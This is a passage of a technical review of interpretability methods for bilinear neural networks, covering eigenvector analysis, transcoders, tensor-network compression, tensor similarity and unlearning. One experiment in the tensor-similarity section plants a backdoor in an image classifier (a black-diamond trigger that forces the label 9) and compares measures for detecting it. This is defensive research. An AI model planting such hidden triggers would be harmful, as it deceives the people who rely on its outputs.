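The mean correlation more than tripled while the usual measures of autoencoder quality barely changed. With short training, the features split into one group with high correlations and another with low ones. The split disappeared as training continued, which Pearce and colleagues describe as a "hidden" transition near convergence. The last doubling of training length still added 0.07 to the mean, so it is unclear where the mean would level off.

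The five cases used the same layer weights and differed only in the output directions. The eigendecomposition was exact in all five, as it is for any output direction. Low rank therefore depends on the directions as well as the layer, and an analyst can't establish it from the weights without first choosing good directions. Pearce and colleagues list the reliance on SAEs, and so on a dataset, among their method's limitations. An analyst can still use the weights to work out how given features interact, but finding the features takes data, and apparently a lot of it.

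The table also has a more encouraging interpretation. The autoencoders learned from activations, without access to the layer's weights. If longer training moves their features towards directions with simple interaction matrices, those directions probably reflect something about how the layer works. Researchers could then use the weights to detect undertrained autoencoders that the reconstruction error would not reveal. The short runs also serve as a rough control, because they show that two components do not fit every direction well.

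But a feature could look low-rank without combining anything if it mostly copies one hidden unit, since a single hidden unit has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Nobody has reported checking for this in these models. Comparing each feature's encoder direction with the columns of the output map P would be an easy first check.

The table also makes the main result look less certain. Even the longest run reached 0.59 with two components, below the 0.65 that Pearce and colleagues report for one component in their main comparison. The five autoencoders had 16 latents per dimension of the layer's output instead of four, and larger dictionaries may need more training. Anyone who repeats the measurement should report the autoencoder's size and training time along with the correlation.

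### Large weights that never matter

Even with good features, not every large interaction would be meaningful. With 2,048 latents on each side of a TinyStories layer, the rewritten tensor has about 4.3 billion distinct entries, all computed from only about 3 million weights. The layer can't keep all the features separate, so their directions overlap, and some pairs will have large weights only because of that overlap.

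*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, shows this problem in an ordinary one-layer transformer. The researchers rewrote the model as 331 million direct weights between words, positions, features and outputs. The word piece "IN" had its strongest direct weight to the ending "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the circuit usually overrode that weight, but whenever it affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

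Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. Weight size was a poor guide to which weights to remove, so the researchers had to estimate each weight's effect over about 537 million tokens. Size was sometimes informative, though. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on characters that it helped to predict.

That model was not bilinear, but a similar problem should arise in a bilinear layer. The weight between two features affects the output only when both are active, so a large weight between features that never occur together in normal text has no effect there. It could still matter on unusual text, which is one reason to keep it. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying the statistics of interactions between active features, which again requires data.

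### Transcoders and gradient-based circuits

Most researchers study existing models, so they need ways to trace features through an ordinary MLP layer. A common approach measures how quickly a later feature changes when an earlier one changes slightly (the gradient), then multiplies that rate by the earlier feature's activation.

The gradient can be misleading in the negation circuit. If the output of the not-good feature is roughly the sentiment strength s times the negation strength n, its gradient with respect to s is n. On a sentence without negation, n is zero, so sentiment appears to have no influence on the feature, even though the weights contain the interaction between sentiment and negation.

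Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, object to gradients for a similar reason. If a test on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, researchers still don't know whether English surnames would do the same. Dunefsky et al. instead use a transcoder, a wide ReLU layer trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input while keeping most of the transcoder's own features inactive. An SAE, by contrast, reconstructs its own input.

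Transcoders make connections between layers easy to calculate. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The activation depends on the text, but the dot product does not. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 4 contributes 2. The researchers can therefore describe a connection for all texts at once, as with a bilinear tensor. In their blind test, a human rater found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, a difference too small to favour either.

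The drawback is that the transcoder only approximates the layer. For example, a bilinear layer can compute an AND of sentiment (s) and negation (n) as s·n, while a transcoder could approximate it with ReLU(s + n − 1). Both give 1 when s and n are 1, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. But when s is 3 and n is 0, the product is 0 and the ReLU formula gives 2. Pearce and colleagues worry about such errors on inputs unlike the training data, and argue that interactions taken from the weights should generalise better.

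No one has tested that argument directly. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs, and Pearce and colleagues did not test their method against transcoders or gradient-based circuits. A fair comparison would be relatively easy to set up. Researchers could train a transcoder on a bilinear layer, use both methods to identify which feature pairs drive an output, and check the methods' predictions on ordinary and unusual text. The bilinear tensor would provide the layer's exact interactions, which are not available for an ordinary layer.

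More recent work supports part of the complaint about transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for gated models and found that many of their features closely match single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the layer's Jacobian, the table of how quickly each output changes with each input. The remaining features agreed poorly with the Jacobian and varied more between training runs. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, compared with only 22,000 in a dictionary of about a million.

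Keeping only the most active neurons and fitting one linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Transcoders did better on rare, specific patterns. When the researchers looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. The implications for bilinear analysis are mixed, because Pearce and colleagues rely on SAE features for output directions, and those features may have the same instability.

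Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron in a gated layer is roughly bilinear when its activation is large. A strongly positive gate value g passes through the activation function almost unchanged, so the neuron computes approximately the product of g and the other linear reading, u. Like x₁x₂, this product can be written in terms of the squares of the sum and difference of its factors. They therefore treat the sum and difference of the neuron's two weight rows as its input directions, one for positive activations and one for negative. If the two rows have equal length, these directions are exactly the eigenvectors of the corresponding bilinear unit. Eigenvector analysis may therefore carry over to the strongest activations of single neurons in deployed models. Whole output features are harder to analyze this way because each sums many neurons, most of which are only weakly active.

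### Languages with known rules

Casper's image task gave researchers a known rule to check their explanations against. In 2026, Riggs proposed doing the same for language by training bilinear transformers on invented languages whose rules the researchers write themselves.

The first model has two layers of attention and no MLP layers. In the language it models, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and other names have their own verbs. Four other rules link words up to eight positions apart. For example, if "beach" has appeared and the current word is "big", the next word is "at".

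Multiplying the model's input and output word matrices gives a table of how each word directly affects the score of the next. This table shows the preferences of "alice" and the other names. In a second table, which shows which earlier words the model attends to, two of the longer rules appear as positive entries and the other two as negative entries. A negative entry doesn't necessarily mean that the model suppresses the rule. Bilinear attention allows negative weights, and a negative weight multiplied by a negative effect on the next word raises that word's score, so the analyst has to read both tables together.

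This is more a demonstration than a test, because Riggs knew the rules before looking at the weights and did not report how many an analyst would recover without knowing them. The model has no MLP layers, so it provides no evidence about the eigenvectors of bilinear MLPs. Riggs plans to add features such as brackets and quotations, and to study how models suppress and correct errors. However, Riggs reports that even toy tasks remain very hard to reverse engineer.

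Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained another two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, this time on The Pile, a large collection of real text. They saved 101 versions during training and compared them using only their weights. Their similarity measure showed several stages with sharp transitions, whereas the other measures mostly separated the earliest versions from the rest. Researchers can therefore use it to detect when the model's computation changed. The authors acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate this more thoroughly than the measure's ability to identify which components are responsible.

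## Following a computation through several layers

The circuits described so far, including the negation circuit, each lie in a single bilinear layer. In a deeper network, each layer after the first takes in products computed by earlier layers. Each layer doubles the degree of the output polynomial, so L layers give degree 2ᴸ. With 512 inputs, one output has 131,328 distinct terms after one layer, about 2.9 billion after two, and about 120 quadrillion after three. The polynomial is still exact, but nobody could read even the two-layer version term by term.

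### Expanding a transformer into paths

Sharkey shortens the list by expanding a transformer into the routes that information takes through it, instead of into products of single inputs. The method comes from earlier work on transformers that had attention but no MLP layers. In a one-layer transformer, the vector that enters the MLP is e + a, where e represents the current word and a is what attention adds to it. Multiplying out the bilinear layer gives

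W(e + a) ⊙ V(e + a) = We ⊙ Ve + Wa ⊙ Ve + We ⊙ Va + Wa ⊙ Va

We ⊙ Ve depends only on the current word. The two middle terms, We ⊙ Va and Wa ⊙ Ve, combine the current word with information from attention, and Wa ⊙ Va combines two pieces of information from attention. If the current word is "not" and attention supplies the mood of an earlier sentence, the middle terms contain their interaction. Swapping W and V exchanges the middle terms, so an analyst can merge them into one symmetric interaction.

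Attention usually has several heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs add up to a. With eight heads, the four terms split into 1, 8, 8 and 64 paths. Nine more paths go around the MLP, one directly from the word to the output and one through each head, which makes 90 in total. Each path has a fixed array of weights that an analyst can compute by multiplying matrices. (Sharkey's final formula leaves the output word matrix out of the MLP paths, which looks like a slip.)

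The attention patterns, however, vary with the input text. They come from a softmax and stay in the formula as they are, so an analyst has to run the model on a text to find out how strongly each path contributes.

The number of paths is a bigger problem. Sharkey leaves the formulas for deeper transformers as "lengthy exercises for the reader". By the same count, adding a second layer with eight heads increases the total from 90 to 656,910, because the second MLP can combine any pair of incoming paths. Bilinear attention removes the softmax, but each attention layer has degree 5, so two have degree 25. Writing out all the terms is therefore impractical beyond a layer or two.

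### Keeping the polynomial in factors

Many calculations don't need the written-out form. The expression (x₁ + … + x₁₀)⁴ has 715 distinct terms when multiplied out, but computing it takes only one sum and two squarings. A stack of bilinear layers is already factored in this way. If b is the first layer's bilinear tensor and c is the second's, the tensor of the whole network is

tₖᵢⱼₗₘ = Σᵣ Σₛ cₖᵣₛ bᵣᵢⱼ bₛₗₘ

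If every level has 512 numbers, t has about 35 trillion entries, while b and c together have 268 million. The formula uses b twice because both inputs of the second layer come from the first. A third layer would need four copies of b, so the structure branches like a tree, but we only have to store each layer once.

These small arrays, joined by sums over shared indices, form a tensor network. Researchers can compute some properties of t by working through its factors one layer at a time. Ordinary layers don't allow this, because a nonlinear function separates their weight matrices.

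### What χ-net showed

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* applies this idea to a trained image classifier called χ-net. The network consists of a linear map from the pixels, a stack of bilinear layers, and a linear map to the class scores. Each layer also receives a constant 1 as input. Without this constant, a network of L layers could produce only terms of degree exactly 2ᴸ. According to the paper, this would likely hurt performance because real problems often depend on lower-degree terms.

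The test data were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The paper compares χ-nets with ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth.

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

χ-nets are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth, although the abstract says they retain "equal accuracy". A four-layer χ-net does about as well as a two-layer ReLU network. The gap could widen with longer training, since the paper reports that more passes over the data help ReLU networks but do not always help χ-nets.

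To simplify the three-layer network, the researchers had to find out which of the 256 directions between each pair of layers mattered. Looking at one layer at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first layer outputs 100x₁² and x₂², and the next map multiplies the first of these by 0.01. The first output looks a hundred times more important, but after the next map the two have equal weight. The researchers' algorithm, called ODT, therefore takes the whole network into account:

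1. Starting from the input, rewrite each layer so that its outputs are orthogonal and of equal size, and pass the leftover matrix up to the next layer.
2. Starting from the output, work out how strongly the rest of the network uses each direction, and rank the directions accordingly.
3. Drop the lowest-ranked directions.

Steps 1 and 2 leave the network's function unchanged. Step 3 introduces an error, which the algorithm bounds relative to the size of the network's tensor. The paper leaves bounding the loss to future work.

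Removing about 70% of the network's directions did not reduce its accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it only slightly. A separate SVD of each layer found between 83 and 229 effective dimensions at the four connections, while ODT found between 2.1 and 13.3. The network as a whole therefore had a simple structure that could not be seen in any single layer.

That structure is largely linear. In the first two layers, interactions with the constant 1 make up about 90% of the norm of the interaction matrices, so these layers mostly add up patterns from the image. Most of the multiplication happens in the last layer. This near-linearity let the researchers trace digits back to the pixels, but it also makes the network an easy case. A purely linear model reaches 23% accuracy, a single bilinear layer reaches 83.8%, and two more layers add 1.6 points. The researchers expect networks with complex interactions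 across layers to be harder to interpret.

Even here, explaining a single prediction required many features. The network correctly classified one image of a 3 that resembled a 9. The feature with the largest positive effect was for the digit 9, but many features with small negative effects lowered the score for 9 until 3 came out slightly ahead. An analyst who kept only the few largest features would have predicted the wrong digit.

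The algorithm also needs a lot of memory for wide networks. Its memory use grows with the cube of the width, from about 17 million numbers per layer at a width of 256 to 69 billion at 4,096.

### Measuring the similarity of whole networks

Researchers can also use tensor networks to compare two models without running them. Comparing raw weights is unreliable because of the symmetries described earlier, and comparing outputs on test data misses any difference that the data don't trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid both problems with tensor similarity, which extends the cosine between two vectors to whole networks. They divide an inner product of the two networks' tensors by the product of their norms, so the result lies between −1 and 1.

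The inner product depends on which inputs matter. They chose independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, for which the average can be worked out exactly from the weights. For two one-layer models without biases, each with one output and a symmetric interaction matrix A or B, it is

⟨A, B⟩ = 2 Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ)(Σᵢ Bᵢᵢ)

and the similarity is ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩). The inner product equals the average of the two outputs multiplied together, over all Gaussian inputs.

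Suppose one model computes x₁x₂ and the other computes x₁x₂ + x₁². Matrix A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and B has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The products of matching entries sum to 0.5, and the diagonal of A sums to 0, so ⟨A, B⟩ = 1. Similarly, ⟨A, A⟩ = 1 and ⟨B, B⟩ = 4, so the similarity is 1/√4 = 0.5.

The table compares this result with two simpler measures and adds two other pairs of models. "Raw weights" means the cosine between the lists of numbers in W and V.

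| Models | Raw weights | Symmetric matrices | Tensor similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, and the same with W and V swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ and x₁(x₁ + x₂) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| x₁² and x₂² | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first pair has a similarity of 1 because the measure depends only on the symmetric tensor, which stays the same when W and V are swapped or any of the other weight symmetries is applied. Multiplying a network's whole output by a positive number doesn't change the similarity either, so two classifiers can have a similarity of 1 even if one is much more confident than the other. The last pair has a positive similarity, although the models use different inputs, because neither output is ever negative.

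For deeper networks, the paper gives a procedure that never builds the full tensor. It keeps a table G of inner products between the two networks' hidden outputs, starting from the identity matrix at the input. At each layer it computes

E = (W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)

and replaces G with P_A E P_Bᵀ. The diagonal of the last G adds up to the inner product. This takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer.

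The procedure does not quite match the Gaussian formula. It has no term for the diagonals, so in the worked example it gives 0.58 instead of 0.50.

Symmetrising each layer separately can miss that two deep networks compute the same function. Suppose one network first computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them, while another first computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both output x₁²x₂². But their first-layer outputs share no terms, so G is zero after one layer and the similarity is zero too. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that they work layer by layer because symmetrising the whole network would require the full tensor. With this procedure, a similarity of 1 proves that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low similarity does not prove that they differ.

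### Four experiments with tensor similarity

The researchers used tensor similarity to compare versions of a network saved at different points in training. In one experiment, a one-layer bilinear network learned the SVHN digits 0 to 4 and then the remaining digits one at a time. The researchers then removed the 9s from the training data, which made the network forget them, and later put them back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the versions trained with 9s from those trained without them. The separation was even sharper when the researchers compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, and the version that had forgotten 9 resembled those that had never learned it. The cosine of the raw weights and a standard measure of output similarity gave much weaker signals.

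In the same experiment, the researchers also compared networks with different random starting weights. They subtracted one network's tensor before it learned 9 from its tensor afterwards, and compared the difference with the versions of a second network. The similarity again fell when the second network forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned 9.

Another experiment added a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when a trigger is present. During further training, 10% of the images carried a small black diamond and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers compared versions of the network saved before and after the attack, measuring how much more similar two versions were when they came from the same period than when they came from different periods. A larger difference is a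 clearer signal of the attack.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity gives a useful warning without any images, though it needs an earlier version of the network for comparison. Further training on clean images would also change the tensor, and a matched run of that training would show how much of the 0.24 comes from the backdoor.

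A third experiment followed a bilinear layer as it learned to add numbers modulo 113. The network memorised its training examples early and only later gave correct answers for new ones, a pattern known as grokking. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples had reached 100%. The fourth experiment, on the two-layer language model described earlier, which has 2.9 million parameters, did not identify what changed at each of the sharp transitions.

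The Gaussian assumption is most questionable for language. A real input is one word out of 4,096, whereas a Gaussian input is a mixture of all of them. The general definition allows a different weighting of inputs, which could come from real data, but the measure would then depend on a dataset.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the assumption on small networks that find the second-highest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions and measured how well tensor similarity correlated with the similarity of the networks' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, because the networks never had to choose that position and many of their weights did not affect the answer. Images often have a similar problem, since some pixels near the edge hardly ever change. The eight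 high correlations may therefore overstate how well tensor similarity works on real data.

### Normalisation layers

Most transformers contain normalisation layers, which are not polynomials. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. It turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) and (3, 0) into about (1.41, 0). The first entry of the output differs even though the first entry of the input is 3 both times, so an analyst can no longer treat the entries separately.

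RMSNorm causes little difficulty for a single bilinear layer F without biases. If it divides x by r, the output is F(x)/r², and each component's share of the output is unchanged. Stacking layers is harder because a transformer adds the layer's output back to its input, which gives x + F(x)/r². Since r² is quadratic in x, this sum is a ratio of polynomials, and the next normalisation layer depends on that ratio. The tensor network methods described above do not cover such ratios.

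Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by changing the normalisation. During training, χ-net divides by an average taken over many images. After training this average is fixed, so the researchers multiply it into a neighbouring weight matrix. The two-layer language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalises only once, just before the output, dividing by a number computed from the vector at the first position of the text. Dividing all the word scores by the same positive number changes the words' probabilities but not their ranking.

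These solutions worked in small models, but Riggs's larger models still use non-polynomial normalisation. Nobody has shown how much performance a large bilinear transformer would lose if all its normalisation had to be polynomial.

*TensorLens* (2026) takes the opposite approach and analyses ordinary transformers without changing them. It writes the whole model, including softmax and normalisation, as one linear map. The coefficients of this map depend on the input, so each new text requires a new tensor. This suits analysts who want to explain a single output of an existing model, but it gives up the main advantage of bilinear networks, where one set of weights describes the computation for all inputs.

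### Whether compressing or comparing is explaining

ODT makes a network smaller, and tensor similarity measures how close two networks are. Whether either explains anything depends on what an explanation has to provide. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) give one answer using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. They separate a model's structure from what its parts compute, and ask for human meanings for both. For example, a variable might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. By this standard, a clear structure is not enough. They point out that one can draw a transformer as a diagram of connected parts, but that its attention heads usually lack human meanings.

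In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) turn the idea into a standard for explanations of neural networks. The explanations of the parts must combine into an explanation of the whole. Each must also be faithful enough that someone who has only the explanation of a component should be able to rebuild that component to within a chosen error. "This layer computes a mathematical function" is true but fails this test. The preferred explanation is the shortest one that passes.

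By this standard, the two networks that compute x₁²x₂² by different steps are different even though they behave identically, because an explanation that describes the steps of one would be wrong for the other. A similarity of 0 is therefore reasonable if the measure is meant to compare how the networks compute their output, but a mistake if it is meant to compare only what they compute. It is a mistake for the purpose of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, who want the measure to ignore whether a mechanism sits in one layer or is spread over several.

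Gauderis and colleagues measure length in bits. Their example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs and four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each block or wire in the diagram.

| Description | Blocks and wires | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts share a hidden layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
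| Colour part has its own input | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last description is the shortest, and it also helps us understand the model best because it shows that the colour scores don't depend on the animal pathway.

Shorter descriptions of a network don't always explain it better, as the paper acknowledges. The table counts only the bits needed to write the network down. Matching its parts to human concepts takes more bits, and their number depends on the reader and can't be measured directly. According to the paper, compression improves an explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to this matching step. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this always holds if the code assigns shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. The result relies heavily on that condition, and whoever designs the code must already know what makes a network easy to interpret in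 order to meet it.

By this standard, χ-net is only partly explained. Cutting each of its connections to 30% leaves about 77 directions per connection. A middle layer then has 77 interaction matrices with 3,003 distinct entries each, or about 231,000 numbers. Many of these numbers are close to zero, and some of the directions look like edges or digits, but someone still has to explain what the remaining parts of the network do.

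Tensor similarity explains less on its own, because it reduces the comparison of two networks to one number. It could be more useful for testing existing explanations. An analyst could build a small bilinear network by hand that does what an explanation claims, and compare it with the trained one. If the similarity is s, the best rescaled copy of the handmade network leaves a share 1 − s² of the trained network's average squared output unexplained, which is about 2% when s is 0.99. The average is over Gaussian inputs, so the unexplained 2% could still determine the output on an unusual image, as it would with a backdoor.

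The bilinear network that Pearce and colleagues trained on Casper's hidden rule would be a good place to try this. One hidden unit and a constant are enough to approximate the rule, so an analyst could write the approximation as a bilinear layer and measure how much of the trained network it accounts for. Subtracting this layer's tensor from the trained network's would leave the unexplained part, which the analyst could then decompose.

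## Whether training keeps components separate

An exact decomposition would be more useful if people could delete one part of a network and leave the rest intact. Removing something a model has learned is called unlearning, and it often damages other abilities because the same weights serve several purposes. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (February 2026), Ojasva Nema and colleagues argue that unlearning does less of this damage in bilinear networks because training keeps their components separate. The paper's derivation holds only under narrow assumptions. In most of its experiments, the function to learn is itself a product, which also gives the bilinear networks a simpler advantage.

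### How the modes separate

Take a bilinear layer with one output and write its interaction matrix as Q = UVᵀ, where the columns of U and V hold the two weight vectors of each hidden unit. Suppose training should turn Q into a target matrix Q*, and the loss is

L = ½‖Q − Q*‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Nema and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which each weight moves down the slope of the loss:

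dU/dt = −(Q − Q*)V and dV/dt = −(Q − Q*)ᵀU

The product rule then gives

dQ/dt = −(Q − Q*)VVᵀ − UUᵀ(Q − Q*)

A singular value decomposition splits the target into modes, Q* = Σᵢ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, whose directions are orthogonal. Suppose that Q already consists of the same modes with different strengths cᵢ. Suppose also that U and V keep the modes apart, so that UUᵀuᵢ = aᵢ²uᵢ and VVᵀvᵢ = bᵢ²vᵢ. Substituting these gives a separate equation for each mode:

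dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ)

Nema and colleagues call this the "non-mixing" property. If the two factors are balanced, aᵢ equals bᵢ. Since cᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, both squares then equal cᵢ, and the equation becomes

dc/dt = −2c(c − s)

To remove a mode, one sets its s to zero and continues training. A mode that starts at c = 2 then follows

c = 2/(1 + 4t)

which is 0.4 at t = 1 and about 0.05 at t = 10. A mode that has already reached its target has c − s = 0, so it stays where it is.

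The removal slows as c shrinks. Halving c from 2 to 1 takes 0.25 units of time, but halving it from 0.05 to 0.025 takes about 10. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, found the same two speeds in networks whose hidden units compute squares. With plenty of data, the loss fell as 1/t² when some components had to vanish, and exponentially when none did. Unbalanced factors speed up the removal. With a = 4 and b = 0.5, c again starts at 2 but reaches 0.05 at about t = 0.23. An analyst who has already identified the mode can subtract it from Q instead of waiting.

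The balanced equation predates the claim about bilinear layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived it for linear networks with two weight matrices, whose product corresponds to UVᵀ. They used it to explain why such networks learn strong patterns first. Starting from c = 0.01, a mode with s = 2 takes 1.3 units of time to reach half its final strength, and a mode with s = 1 takes 2.3. The separation therefore comes from multiplying two matrices. Bilinear layers benefit because that product determines their output directly, whereas a ReLU layer applies a nonlinear function between the two matrices.

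### What the derivation assumes

Clean modes in Q are not enough, because the hidden units can still mix them. Suppose the two factors of each unit read different inputs, x and z, and a network has two units:

(2x₁)(z₁ + z₂) + (x₂ − 2x₁)z₂ = 2x₁z₁ + x₂z₂

The output has two orthogonal modes, but both units contribute to x₁z₂, where their contributions cancel. If we then train the network to keep only x₂z₂, the formula for dQ/dt gives initial rates of −2 for x₁z₂ and 4 for x₂z₁, although neither product belongs to the old function or the new one. Further training should remove these terms, but until then they are errors in the part that was supposed to stay unchanged. The derivation by Nema and colleagues does not cover this case because it treats V as aligned whenever the modes are orthogonal.

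If the whole matrices were balanced, meaning UᵀU = VᵀV, the problem could not arise, because Q would then determine both UUᵀ and VVᵀ. Gradient flow never changes the difference UᵀU − VᵀV, so a network that starts with tiny weights stays nearly balanced. But *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that standard initialisation methods do not automatically give balance. Nema and colleagues assume small starting weights in their derivation, but their two-task experiment used Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that doesn't make the weights especially small. They also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight and so may not preserve the difference.

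These departures may do little harm. Saxe and colleagues found their formula a good approximation to simulations that started from small random weights, although competition between modes delayed learning. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives exact solutions for a wider range of starting weights, including cases where a trained network learns a new target. Such retraining is closer to unlearning than training from scratch is, but the networks are still linear.

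The choice of loss matters more. In practice nobody compares Q with Q* directly, because training only compares outputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the inner product behind tensor similarity gives the average squared error. With a symmetric error D = Q − Q*, it takes the form that Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, use to study training:

average of (xᵀDx)² = 2‖D‖² + (tr D)²

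The first term matches the loss in the derivation, apart from a constant factor. The second contains the trace of D, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the errors in all the modes. It appears because the average output error is tr D, and the network can reduce that average by changing any mode. When each hidden unit computes a square, the training equation of Martin and colleagues gives

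dcᵢ/dt = 4cᵢ(sᵢ − cᵢ) + 2cᵢ Σⱼ(sⱼ − cⱼ)

Suppose a network has modes of strength 2 and 1, and the first mode's target changes to zero. The second mode has no error of its own, but the two errors sum to −2, so the second mode starts to shrink at a rate of 4. In the numerical solution of the two equations, it falls to about 0.80 before it recovers.

If the network has too few hidden units, the interference is permanent. With target eigenvalues of 3, 2 and 1 but only two units, the network learns 3.25 and 2.25, because it spreads part of the missing third mode over the other two. Removing the third mode from the target then changes the learned values to 3 and 2, even though the network never represented that mode.

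A suitable bias can eliminate the trace term. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) does this by subtracting each unit's average output. The term also disappears when the two factors receive independent inputs, as in some of the experiments by Nema and colleagues. It remains a problem for an ordinary bilinear layer without biases, where both factors receive the same input. Correlations between real inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, can couple the modes even without a trace term. Saxe and colleagues avoid this by assuming uncorrelated inputs.

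### Removing one of two tasks

Nema and colleagues first tested unlearning on two tasks that are both products. Each input was a pair of tokens from a set of 500, and each token had an embedding, a vector of 32 numbers. If the two embeddings are e and e′, task A is

60(u₁·e)(v₁·e′)

Task B has the same form, with directions u₂ and v₂. The networks first learned the sum of the tasks and were then trained on B alone. A score for each task measured how strongly the network still computed it, and the correct score for a task it should keep was 60.

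When the two tasks used perpendicular directions, the multiplicative networks (bilinear, SwiGLU, and GeGLU, which has GELU in its gate) suppressed A and kept B at about 60. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid reached only about 30 on B. When the tasks were identical, the multiplicative networks learned a score of about 120 and then halved it, while the others reached only about 50.

The low ReLU score does not show that unlearning damaged task B, because the score was already too low after the first stage. Nema and colleagues measured distortion as the distance between the retained task's score and its ideal value. A network that scored 30 both before and after unlearning would therefore have a distortion of 30, even though unlearning did no harm. Comparing each network's score on B before and after unlearning would distinguish poor learning from damage.

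The scores may also be unfair to ReLU. Nema and colleagues read the bilinear network's score from its weights. For the others, they measured the output on a single input whose two halves were the task's own directions, such as u₁ and v₁. The correct output for this input is 60, whereas for random embeddings of length 1, the outputs in training have a standard deviation of 60/32, or about 1.9. This puts the correct output about 32 standard deviations from the average. A bilinear network that has learned the product automatically gets the right answer there, but a ReLU network could fit the training data well and still be wrong so far outside it.

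The bilinear network also had the advantage of receiving the two embeddings separately and multiplying a linear map of one by a linear map of the other, so one hidden unit was enough for each task. The other networks received both embeddings as one long vector. *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* shows that multiplicative layers strictly enlarge the set of functions a network can represent, so we would expect them to do well when the target is a product. A fairer comparison would use a target that neither kind of network can represent exactly, and would start the unlearning only once both fit it equally well.

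SwiGLU and GeGLU also did well without separate inputs, which is encouraging for deployed language models. But this result weakens the link with the derivation, because neither layer has a fixed matrix Q for gradient flow to act on. Multiplication in general may therefore matter more than the exact non-mixing property.

The derivation shows that modes don't mix, but this doesn't extend to tasks, which can overlap even though modes are orthogonal. When two tasks overlap, the modes of their sum are mixtures of both, just as the eigenvectors for two overlapping detectors pointed along the detectors' sum and difference. Removing one task would then require changing several modes at once. Nema and colleagues varied the overlap and found less distortion in the multiplicative networks at every level of overlap, but the non-mixing result does not explain this for partly overlapping tasks.

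### Two tasks that share an input

A second experiment split the input into three blocks of 16 numbers and combined two tasks that both use the middle block:

y = x₁ᵀAx₂ + x₂ᵀBx₃

The aim was to remove the first term and keep the second. The bilinear network received the whole input in both factors, so it had to learn which blocks to multiply. The only comparison was with a ReLU network.

After training, nearly all the bilinear network's hidden units served one task or were inactive, while most of the ReLU network's units responded to all three blocks. Nema and colleagues ranked the units by their contribution to the first task and deleted them in that order. In the bilinear network, they could eliminate nearly all performance on the first task and keep over 90% of performance on the second. In the ReLU network, performance on both tasks deteriorated together.

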